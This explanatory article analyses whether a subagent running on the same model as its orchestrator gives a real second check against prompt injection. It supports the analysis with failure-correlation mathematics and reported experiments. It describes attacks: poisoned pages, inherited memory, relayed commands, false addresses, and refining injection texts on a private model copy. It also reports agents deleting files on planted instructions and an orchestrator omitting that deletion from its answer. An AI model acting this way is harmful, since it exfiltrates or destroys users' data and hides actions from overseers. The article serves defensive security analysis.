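# Correlated vulnerabilities when an AI orchestrator and its subagents run on the same model

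## What do an orchestrator and its subagents share when they run on one model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one short fragment (a token) at a time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an e-mail account, by ordinary software that runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results to it. Long jobs are hard for a single agent because everything it reads adds to the text its model has to process. Many developers therefore split the work between one agent, the orchestrator, which plans the task, and other agents, the subagents, which get their parts of it from the orchestrator rather than directly from a person. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding assistants, work this way.

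The orchestrator and its subagents often run on the same model. An attacker who tricks the orchestrator may still need a subagent to carry out the harmful part. The subagent might decline, but if it runs on the same model, it could easily fall for the same trick, so it may not be a reliable second safeguard.

### How an orchestrator delegates

A model works from its context, which is all the text in its input at a given moment, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the agent's role and rules.

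After reading the request, and perhaps some outside material, the orchestrator delegates part of the job by writing a brief, and the software starts a subagent with a new context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent's context in Claude Code holds its own system prompt, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not hold the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. The subagent does its work, often with many tool calls, and sends back a final report. Only this report enters the orchestrator's context, not the raw material behind it. OpenAI recommends subagents in Codex because they keep search results and test logs out of the main thread and return summaries to the main agent.

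A hop is a handover of instructions or results from one agent to another. By default, Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, so an instruction can pass through three hops before any agent acts on it.

Products differ in how much of the orchestrator's memory they pass to a subagent along with the brief. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes three modes, in which a subagent inherits all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none. Claude Code offers the first mode as a "fork", a subagent that starts with the entire conversation. An ordinary Claude Code subagent gets only the brief and the shared project files, which is close to the third mode. The choice affects security because a subagent that inherits everything also inherits any malicious instructions in its parent's memory. Cai and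 colleagues built working attacks of this kind against OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and repeated them with models from five other vendors. They attribute the vulnerability to the framework's handling of memory, not to any particular model.

### A poisoned page and a harmful brief

Suppose a small company asks an orchestrator to compare three suppliers. The orchestrator can read the web, and its subagents can open the company's files and send messages. The orchestrator reads a supplier's web page that contains planted text, mistakes the text for part of its job, and briefs a subagent to collect the company's private contracts and send them to an outside address.

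The planted text is a prompt injection: text in material an agent reads that the attacker intends the agent to obey as an instruction. Injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The supplier attack may not need a jailbreak, because people ask agents to send files every day and nothing about the act itself would trigger a refusal. The problem is that the user never asked for it. If the attacker wanted the subagent to write malicious software, the brief would probably have to work as a jailbreak too.

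The attack has to get past two agents here, since the orchestrator could have ignored the planted text and the subagent can still decline the brief. Security engineers use the term defense in depth for several protections in a row, all of which an attack must defeat. Per-hop skepticism means that each agent judges the instructions it receives instead of assuming that the sender is sound. Whether this amounts to defense in depth depends on how differently the agents judge.

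The subagent has never seen the poisoned page and has only the orchestrator's order. Anthropic states that a Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction and acts on them within its own permission settings. No agent's message can change those settings or count as the user's approval for a pending permission request. Claude Code treats the subagent's report more cautiously. It adds a header marking that any instructions in the report carry no authority from the user, and it scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions certain permission settings. The scan matches patterns and does not judge whether the content is malicious. In the supplier example, the harmful instruction goes from the orchestrator to the subagent, so neither the header nor the scan applies to it.

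### What two copies have in common

A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training that normally stay unchanged while the model is in use. All agents in a same-model system run on identical weights, while a mixed-model system uses two or more different models.

An orchestrator and subagents that run on one model have the same weights and training, so they share the same knowledge, habits and learned refusals. If training leaves the model inclined to treat a certain kind of text as a legitimate order, every copy has that inclination. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the resulting danger "monoculture collapse", in which agents on similar models show correlated vulnerabilities to the same inputs. They list it among six failure modes that organisations should look for when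 they deploy several agents together.

The agents share the model's weights, and what else they share depends on how the developer set up the system. The table shows the two kinds of subagent in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| | Ordinary subagent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parent's, unless someone sets another model | The parent's |
| System prompt | Its own | The parent's |
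| Conversation so far | None; it gets a brief | All of it |
| Project instruction files | Loaded at the start, though some subagents skip them | Inherited with the conversation |
| Tools | The parent's, minus some | Exactly the parent's |
| Random draws when generating text | Its own | Its own |

In Codex, too, a subagent inherits the parent's sandbox (the limits on which files and networks it can touch) and, unless its own file sets others, the parent's connections to outside tools. An attacker who planted text in one of the shared project files would reach the orchestrator and most of its subagents directly, without needing the orchestrator to mislead them.

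Two copies of a model behave differently only because of chance and the text each one reads. Let p(x) be the probability that the model carries out a harmful instruction when its context is x. In a same-model system, p is the same for both agents. The orchestrator's risk is p(x₁), where x₁ includes the poisoned page, and the subagent's risk is p(x₂), where x₂ includes the brief. An agent's role is also text in its context, so a system prompt that tells the subagent to be suspicious changes x₂ but not p.

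The subagent sees different text from the orchestrator, which could make it either harder or easier to fool. The orchestrator writes the brief in its own words, so the wording that misled it may never reach the subagent. But the subagent may also lack the evidence that something is wrong. The orchestrator has the user's request in its context, and nothing in a comparison of suppliers calls for mailing out contracts. An ordinary subagent may have only the order to mail them. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes this as a structural drawback of splitting work, because no single agent holds the full context.

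A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with exactly the same context compute practically the same probabilities but can still give different answers. So a subagent may refuse a brief that another copy would have carried out.

I would not count on this kind of luck for much protection. Suppose the brief in the supplier example gets a subagent to comply 70 times out of 100. If the first subagent refuses, a misled orchestrator can start another one, and the chance that at least one of the two complies is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Claude Code gives each new subagent a fresh context with no record of the earlier refusal, and Anthropic limits how many subagents can run at once but not how many a session can start in total. The orchestrator does receive a report of the refusal, though, which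 might make it reconsider.

### Which model a subagent gets

Claude Code and Codex both run subagents on their parent's model by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a Claude Code subagent takes the model of the conversation that starts it, and a subagent started by another subagent takes the model of its immediate parent. A notable exception is Explore, a built-in subagent for searching code. When the main conversation runs on Anthropic's model Fable, Explore runs on Opus for customers who connect through a Claude subscription or an Anthropic account, but stays on Fable for those who connect through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. According to OpenAI, Codex passes on both the parent's model and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends before it answers.

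These defaults change. In older Claude Code documentation, a subagent ran on Sonnet, a mid-range model, if its definition named no model. Wang and Mannby, who tested both products in 2026, say that each product starts a cheaper subagent by default, which does not match what either company now documents. Their experiments paired Anthropic's Opus 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra. These mixed-model systems have their own weakness when the cheaper model is easier to deceive.

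Users can override the default in both products, but the products differ in which setting takes precedence. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can name a model when it starts a subagent, and that choice overrides the one in the subagent's definition file. An orchestrator under an attacker's influence could therefore, in principle, pick the model of the subagent that might have caught the problem. A setting that forces one model on all subagents removes this choice. In Codex, a model named in a custom subagent's file overrides the one specified in the launch request.

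Builders run subagents on the orchestrator's model partly for quality. OpenAI advises starting with GPT-5.6 for most tasks in Codex, and Anthropic's older documentation recommended that subagents inherit the main model for consistent capabilities and response style. Copying the parent can also cost less. A fork in Claude Code reuses computation already done on the parent's context, so Anthropic considers it cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background.

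The case for a cheaper model is stronger when the job is small. Subagents use their own tokens, and OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6-terra as the faster, less expensive option for lighter work. In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that since GPT-5.6 arrived, subagents had taken the parent's settings, which ruled out combining a more capable model for planning with cheaper ones for the work. OpenAI now documents several ways to set that up. In another post, *Feature request*, a user objects that routine lookups at an inherited high reasoning setting use far more of a usage allowance than expected. Neither post mentions security. Both concern price and speed, and I suspect that is how most people choose a subagent's model.

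Even a builder who mixes models may take them all from one company. OpenAI's sample setup for code review uses three subagents on three different OpenAI models.

### The question, stated exactly

P(R | O) is the probability that the subagent refuses (R) given that an attack has already fooled the orchestrator into issuing a harmful brief (O).

A developer can test a model alone on a collection of harmful instructions and find that it refuses, say, 95% of them. That figure is P(R) for the collection. It is a poor guide to P(R | O) for the subagent in the supplier example, which gets its brief from an orchestrator that the attack has already beaten. If the attacks that beat the orchestrator tend to be ones its copies are also bad at spotting, P(R | O) will be lower than P(R), possibly far lower.

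A refusal here means that the subagent declines because it judges the order to be wrong. If the upload fails because the subagent has no permission to send messages, the company's contracts are just as safe, but that doesn't count as a refusal, since the permission setting would have stopped a gullible subagent too. A subagent that tries to send the files and fails hasn't refused either.

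## How much does a second check add if both can fail together?

Three numbers determine P(R | O): the orchestrator's miss rate, the subagent's miss rate, and the correlation between their failures. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs or actions that it lets through. Each agent counts as a check here, so an orchestrator misses an attack when it obeys planted text, and a subagent misses one when it carries out the harmful brief. Failure correlation, written φ (phi), measures how strongly two checks tend to miss the same cases. It is 0 if their misses coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always miss together.

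### The joint miss rate

Call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. The share of attacks that get past both checks is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If the checks are independent, the probability that both fail is p₁p₂. The other term is what the overlap adds. It contains a square root because φ is a correlation coefficient, the covariance of two yes/no outcomes divided by the product of their standard deviations. A yes/no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The formula only rearranges that definition, so it assumes nothing about how the checks work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies it to stacks of jailbreak defenses.

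Suppose that each check misses 10% of attacks.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of one check's misses that the other stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the other check is a subagent, the last column is P(R | O). A developer who tested the subagent alone would see it refuse 90% of harmful briefs, but at φ = 0.43 it refuses only about half of those a misled orchestrator sends it.

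The value 0.43 is the median φ for pairs of LLM judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). These judges are language models that approve or reject another agent's proposed actions. They ran on different models, so two copies of one model could well have a higher φ.

Correlation reduces the gain from a second check but doesn't remove it unless the two always fail together. If each check misses a fraction p of attacks and their misses have correlation φ, the second stops a further p(1 − p)(1 − φ) of all attacks. For p = 10%, that is 9% at φ = 0, 5.1% at φ = 0.43 and nothing at φ = 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point for unequal checks, where the second helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through. But when misses are positively correlated, multiplying the miss rates underestimates how many attacks get through. Two independent 10% checks let through a tenth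 of what one would, whereas at φ = 0.43 they let through about half. Each added check can also reject legitimate work. A stack misses an attack only if every layer misses it, as Yang points out, but it raises a false alarm if any layer does.

A raw φ can mislead when one check is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 5% of attacks and the other 20%, and every attack that gets past the better check also gets past the weaker one. The weaker check then adds nothing, yet φ is only 0.46. This is because φ cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. For miss rates p₁ ≤ p₂, its maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), so Yang also reports φ as a fraction of this maximum.

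Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula applies to two checks that see the same input side by side, while in a running system one layer can change what the next one sees. This matters a lot for an orchestrator and its subagent, because one reads the poisoned page and the other reads a brief. The formula still works if a tester records whether each agent complied with each attack. But if the tester measures φ by showing the same text to both copies, the result may differ from the φ of the working system.

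### Why identical copies fail together

When two copies read the same attack, they fail independently because each makes its own random draws. But some attacks work better than others, so across a mixed set of attacks the copies fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied this question for redundant software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computer take a majority vote of the results, so that no single team's bug could do harm. The chance that two programs fail together is the product of their failure rates only if they fail independently.

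For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on x. Pick two programs at random. On a given input they both fail with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other. Now let the input vary as well. The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

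joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how widely θ spreads across inputs. It is never negative, so the joint rate cannot fall below the independent value, and the two are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

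Programs that fail equally often on every input fail independently, however high θ is. Even programs that almost never fail can be strongly correlated if their failures occur on the same few inputs.

Copies of a language model resemble the machine parts in Hughes's 1987 model even more than they resemble the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) compares the two theories. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, a given program always fails on the same inputs, and the only thing left to chance is which program a team writes. Hughes's parts have identical designs, but any of them may work or fail under the same conditions. Littlewood's example is a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one has failed to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. The mathematics is the same in both theories. For copies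 of a model, θ(x) is the chance that attack x fools one copy.

Suppose that 90% of attacks fool a copy 2% of the time and the remaining 10% fool it 82% of the time. The average rate at which attacks fool one copy is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. The rate at which they fool both copies is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that independence would give. The correlation φ between the two failures is 0.64.

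The gap arises because an attack that has fooled one copy is more likely to be one of the effective ones. Any given attack has a 10% chance of belonging to the effective tenth. Once it has fooled one copy, that chance rises to 82%, and the attack has a 68% chance of fooling the other copy too. P(R | O) is therefore 32%, although the model on its own resists 90% of attacks.

Adding more copies reduces the risk slowly. An attack that must get past three copies succeeds 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the copies failed independently. With ten copies it still succeeds 1.4% of the time, compared with one in ten billion under independence.

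A majority vote among copies does much worse, since an attack then needs to fool just over half of them. With the same numbers, a vote of three copies goes wrong on 9.3% of attacks, barely better than a single copy's 10%. With five copies the figure is 9.6%, and it approaches 10% as more are added, because an attack that fools each copy 82% of the time will almost always fool most of a large group. Eckhardt and Lee also found in their examples that adding programs can make a vote less reliable when some inputs defeat more than half of all programs.

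The variance and φ also depend on the mix of attacks. An attacker who has learned which attacks belong to the effective tenth will use only those. Every attack then works on each copy 82% of the time, so the variance and φ are both zero. The copies' failures are statistically independent, but both copies still fail together 67% of the time. A low φ is reassuring only alongside low miss rates on the attacks a real opponent would choose. Yang measured the 0.43 without an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts to the defenses, and warns against reading such figures as a worst case. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who did use adaptive attackers, treat a stack's diversity as a joint property of the defenses, the attacker and the protected model.

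### Unlike components

A second check does not have to share the first one's difficult cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint rate for one program of each kind becomes

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

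The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if B tends to do well where A does badly. The pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose we add a second model to the previous example. Like the first, it falls for a tenth of the attacks 82% of the time and for the rest 2% of the time. How much the second model helps depends on how many of the attacks that usually fool it also usually fool the first.

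| Share of hard attacks in common | Joint miss rate | φ | P(R \| O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 0.64 | 32% |
| Half | 3.6% | 0.28 | 64% |
| A tenth | 1% | 0 | 90% |
| None | 0.36% | −0.07 | 96% |

In the row with no overlap, the two models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If they share just a tenth of their hard attacks, the joint failure rate exactly equals the independent value, and every further shared attack raises it above that value.

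Littlewood shows that, all else being equal, two parts of the same type are the worst case. If a second model has the same average failure rate as the first, and its failure rates vary as much across attacks, the two cannot fail together more often than two copies of the first would. But a cheap model that falls for far more attacks can leave a system worse off than a second copy would. The result also applies to attacks that have to get past both agents, and in some systems fooling one is enough.

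The same formula applies to an orchestrator and a subagent running on the same model. θ_A is the probability that an attack's planted text fools the orchestrator, and θ_B is the probability that the resulting brief fools the subagent. Only tests can show how much a different role, prompt or brief makes these two probabilities differ.

The failure probability θ(x) for a given input x is easier to estimate for a language model than for the software these theories describe. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that nobody could realistically estimate θ(x) for a new program, because that would take a large number of separately written versions. With a language model, a developer can run the same attack a few hundred times and count the failures. It is harder to assemble a set of attacks that resembles what an opponent would try.

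### Programs that different people wrote

The theory shows that independent work does not guarantee independent failure, but not how large the effect is in practice. Knight and Leveson measured it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

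Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random test cases and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Each output had 241 values, and one wrong value counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson calculated a z-score, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, of 100.51. Any score above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

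Knight and Leveson looked for the causes in the code. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers have limited arithmetic precision. More than one student had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults. In a questionnaire, the students gave strikingly similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, as a theory of uneven difficulty would predict. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

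They cautioned that the programs were small, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result concerned a single problem. They found the method less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but did not call it useless. Littlewood and colleagues stress that, in the same data, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

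Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding products running 23 different models, asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust, and got 48 programs that passed the same entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

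Both experiments studied accidental bugs using random inputs. They are good evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes and that redundancy helps anyway. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs that make the versions fail together.

### One number for the overlap

When several components fail because of something they share, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. A traditional way to allow for it is the beta factor, the probability that when one channel of a redundant system fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. According to Littlewood, earlier writers on hardware reported data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. In their example, two of three channels must work, and the system must fail less than once in a thousand demands. If the channels failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time and still meet the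 target. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each had to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are correlated at φ = 0.43, the second check also misses 49% of the attacks that the first one misses. The beta factor is slightly lower because it excludes misses that would coincide by chance, but it is still above the range for hardware.

Littlewood doubts that the beta factor stays constant as components improve. Improving each channel may mostly remove faults that the channels do not share. In the 90/10 example, suppose further training makes the model immune to the attacks that used to fool it 2% of the time and does nothing about the others. Its miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but the chance that a second copy repeats a failure rises from 68% to 82%, and the joint rate stays at about 6.7%. A developer who applied the old beta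 factor to the improved model would underestimate the joint rate.

Yang proposes a different summary, the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It answers the question of how many independent checks, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would let through as much as the real stack does. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product:

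layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two independent checks count as 2 layers, and two equally good checks that always fail together count as 1. For the pair with 10% miss rates and φ = 0.43, dividing the log of the rate at which both miss by the log of one check's miss rate gives ln(0.0487) / ln(0.1) = −3.02 / −2.30, or about 1.3 layers. Two copies in the 90/10 example count as 1.2 layers. Two models with entirely different hard attacks count as 2.4, because they miss the same attack less often than independent checks would.

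The layer count measures how much the checks' failures overlap, not how accurate the checks are. Two independent checks that each miss 30% of attacks count as a full 2 layers but let 9% of attacks through. The 1.3-layer pair is safer because it lets through only 4.9%.

The layer count needs a further correction when the checks are unequal. In the pair where one check misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 20%, the weaker check adds nothing if it misses everything the better one does, but the pair also comes out at 1.3 layers. Yang therefore reports each count with its floor, the value it would have if the misses overlapped as much as possible. The floor is 1.3 for that pair and 1 for two checks that each miss 10%.

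## Why might an attack that fools the orchestrator also fool its subagents?

Planted text that has misled an orchestrator can affect a subagent in three ways. The orchestrator may copy the text into the brief, restate it as an order in its own words, or pass on a false fact from it along with a perfectly normal order. In the supplier example, they would look like this:

| | What the subagent receives | What it would have to notice |
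|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The passage from the supplier's page | The passage comes from a stranger, not from the user |
| Restated order | An order from the orchestrator to send the contracts to an outside address | The user never asked for this |
| False fact | A routine order to ask the supplier for prices, with an address the attacker controls | The address is wrong |

Both agents read roughly the same input only when the orchestrator copies the attack text to the subagent. If it instead restates the attacker's order or passes on a false fact, the subagent reads something different from what fooled the orchestrator, so their shared weights matter less.

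### Copied text

An orchestrator can unintentionally expose a subagent to planted text. It may paste the supplier's page into the brief so the subagent doesn't have to download it, start a fork that inherits the whole conversation, or send the subagent to read the page directly.

Cai and colleagues showed that a subagent can inherit planted instructions, using a harmless rule in place of an attack. They told OpenClaw's main agent to read a shared file and report its contents whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then started a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When the subagent received a message with the keyword, it read the file and reported the contents, although nobody had given it the rule. Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt for its role, so planted text reaches the subagent only if the parent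 includes it in that prompt. Cleaning the orchestrator's memory does not help a subagent that is already running, because the subagent keeps the copy it started with.

Since the attack reaches the subagent intact, the calculation for two copies reading the same attack applies almost directly. But the subagent has a different role and may find the text in its brief instead of on a web page. Text in the brief could be more convincing, because the subagent's legitimate orders also come from there.

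*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator on MiniMax-M3 managed four subagents on MiniMax-M2.5. A user wanted information from a local page about Python programming, and the page contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The subagent assigned the job deleted the file. A second subagent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page independently, confirmed that the reported content was accurate, and also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and did not mention the deletion in its final answer. A single run can't show how often such double failures happen, but this one illustrates a hazard of checking work by rereading the source, which exposes another copy of the model to the same attack.

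A subagent on a different model might have ignored the instruction, though some attacks carry over between developers' models.

### Restated orders

When a fooled orchestrator gives the subagent an order in its own words, it leaves out the attacker's wording, which contained both the trick and the evidence of it. The subagent sees only a short, clear order from the orchestrator.

The orchestrator's mistake was to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. Developers label each part of a model's context as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and train the model to give these sources different authority. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal computations of four models to estimate which source the model was attributing a text to. Even when users' messages were labelled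 as tool output, the classifiers gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the classifiers rated the command least likely to be a user's words, and 70% of the time when they rated it most likely.

The attack can fool the subagent even if the subagent doesn't make this mistake, because the brief really is an instruction from the orchestrator. A model that always identified the source of a text correctly would still find nothing wrong with the source. The subagent can only object to the act itself or refuse to trust what the orchestrator tells it.

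Models seem to be bad at refusing malicious commands from other agents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models to run malicious software on the machine that hosted them. They delivered the command directly in a prompt, hidden in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question, or through another agent that had read such a document. The direct prompt worked on 17 models, all but Llama 4. The document worked on 15, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. All 18 ran the command when another agent sent it. Five models identified the directly sent command as malicious and ran it anyway.

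The 100% figure is less dramatic than it looks because Lupinacci and colleagues tried six texts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied on 10% of attempts would count as vulnerable about 85% of the time. Still, models complied with other agents more than occasionally. The most effective text sent through another agent had a success rate of 100%, compared with 78% for the most effective text in a document.

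The evidence that models obey an agent after resisting a document comes from three models, because the other 15 fell for both attacks. The experiment also changed more than the sender, so the receiving agent's role may explain some of the compliance. Its whole job was to execute what the other agent sent, and its system prompt contained little about security. All 18 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

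In a further test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only a tool for testing network connections. All three still ran the attacker's command through this tool when it came directly or from a document. None did when another agent relayed the request. The receiving agent picked out only the address to test. Lupinacci and colleagues think this happened because the tool was limited and nobody had manipulated the receiving agent. But with a more versatile file-search tool, all three models carried out the attack in the multi-agent setup too.

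In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents that analysed financial filings, using 14 types of attack with 50 texts each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. Attacks through documents and tool results succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents 31%. These results do not contradict those of Lupinacci and colleagues, who sent the same commands through each channel, because Paul and Nandy used different texts against different agents. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all older models, and reported the highest rate among the three. Even so, an agent that obeys almost a third of malicious messages is a weak barrier.

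Using a different model for the subagent might not help much here. Every model in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues complied with another agent at least once, so the weakness seems common to language models in general rather than a result of sharing the orchestrator's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise reports that subagents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

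If the attacker wants something that models normally refuse, though, such as help with a weapon, the orchestrator may have agreed only because of the planted text. A subagent with the same weights may still refuse if it never reads that text. This doesn't help in the supplier example, because models wouldn't normally refuse that request.

### False facts

Suppose the user also asks for a price quote from the cheapest supplier. The poisoned page gives a false contact address, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to send the company's requirements there. The subagent does what the user wanted, except that the message goes to the attacker. This may not strictly be a prompt injection, because the planted text does not have to contain an instruction.

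A subagent that scrutinises its orders will find nothing to refuse, so P(R | O) is close to zero for any model that doesn't check the supplier's e-mail address. A copy of the orchestrator's model has the same knowledge, so if the orchestrator couldn't tell that the address was false, the subagent probably can't either. A different model would hardly do better, since no model is likely to have learned a small supplier's address. A second model helps only if it knows something the first model doesn't that contradicts the claim. Otherwise, someone has to check the address against another source.

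False facts can also concern safety. In another experiment by Cai and colleagues, the main agent read a shared file containing "SAFE" and wrote a note that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a subagent playing the compromised agent overwrote the file, so the note was now wrong but stayed in place. Cai and colleagues point out that if a file is large or hard to recheck, the system may go on trusting it. An agent that reads only the note has no reason to doubt it, whatever model it runs on.

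A subagent can also pass a false statement to the orchestrator. Paul and Nandy describe a compliance agent that reads a planted instruction to approve everything and sends its approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without checking. In their tests, attacks that used one agent's output to corrupt the orchestrator's combined results succeeded 28% of the time.

### One text, many copies

An attacker who knows which model a system runs on can often get access to the same model and test planted texts on it. Because the weights are identical, a text that works in these tests has a good chance of working on the target.

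Finding a text that fools a model can take a lot of work. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which teams tried to get prompt injections past various defenses. Teams that eventually succeeded had an average of 89 failed submissions before their first success when the defense was a text classifier, and 506 when it was an LLM judge. The number varied widely between teams, with standard deviations larger than the averages. If the orchestrator and its subagents run on the same model, the attacker has to do this work only once. In a mixed-model system, the same text may have to fool two models, which takes longer if few texts fool both.

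In the 90/10 example, an attacker does best by using only texts from the effective tenth, and can find one with a little testing. Suppose the attacker tries texts on a private copy and keeps the first one that works twice in a row. At that example's success rates (82% and 2%), this takes about 15 texts and 16 runs on average, and the chosen text has a 99% chance of belonging to the effective tenth. The real numbers will be different, but a few repeated tests are enough to separate reliable texts from those that worked by chance whenever the two groups' success rates differ this much.

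Copies can also pass an attack to each other. The survey of agent security cites an experiment in which an image planted in one agent jailbroke more than a million others. The compromised agents relayed the image in their normal messages, so the attacker did not need access to the channels between them.

The attacker's private copy has the same weights as the target, but the target's system prompt and tools may be secret, and they can change how well a text works. Being able to reuse a text against the subagent matters mainly when the subagent reads it. If the orchestrator instead restates the attacker's order or passes on a false fact, the text only has to fool the orchestrator. The attacker can still reuse that text against other companies whose orchestrators run on the same model.

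### Variation between runs

Because models draw their output at random, a text can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so copies are correlated but not identical. It follows from Eckhardt and Lee's formula that, for two copies that read the same text,

φ = variance of θ / (p(1 − p))

where θ is the success rate of each text and p is the average rate. φ reaches 1 only if every text either always works or never does. Repeated runs on one model are enough to estimate φ for copied text. For a restated order, the developer has to test the briefs that the orchestrator actually writes.

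*Decision Hijacking* (2026) found very stable attack success rates when it tested Jev, a system that chooses among set options and assigns probabilities to them. The experiment ran the same 510 attack cases in three separate rounds of five calls each. In 506 of the cases, Jev selected the attacker's option equally often in every round. But the attacks raised the probability of that option by only about 4 percentage points on average, so much of the agreement may come from attacks that failed every time. Jev also only selected actions and did not carry out tasks, so an agent working through a long job could vary more.

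Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, give the example of a jailbreak text that works in 5 out of 10 attempts although its method has a published success rate of 80%. They tested four jailbreak methods on five models from Meta, Google and IBM, using an LLM judge to decide whether each attack had succeeded. When they required ten "harmful" verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. The drop vanished when they made the judge deterministic, so it came entirely from the judge's randomness and not from the attacked models. Changing the attacked model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, moved success rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction.

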